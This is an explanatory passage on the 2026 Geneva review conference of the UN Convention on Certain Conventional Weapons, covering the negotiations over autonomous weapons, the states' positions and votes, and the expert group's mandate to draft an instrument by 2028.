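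The dispute reached a critical point at the Seventh Review Conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. The convention has 128 members and separate protocols for different weapons. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair in a UN transcript. Its earlier task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. But the ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles, and that the final text omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support.

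The group's description of autonomous weapons also excludes weapons when the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the time. That is sensible for a HARM missile, but it could become a loophole if a government claimed that choosing a petrol station was specific enough, even though software chose what to hit there.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge members of the convention to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted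 against, and China abstained.

The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough in Geneva. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any one country can block a decision. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the adopted final document, the members told the expert group to produce an instrument by 2028 but still did not decide its legal nature. The document avoids the word "negotiate". The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and their report will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The instrument will set out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs developing.

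Switzerland's ambassador, who chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, and the group has moved from collecting elements for an instrument to writing it. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair. The group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so a single state could prevent it from recommending a protocol. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. If the United States and Russia stayed out, accidents with their weapons would remain subject to the existing law of war and to whatever level of failure their own officials accepted.
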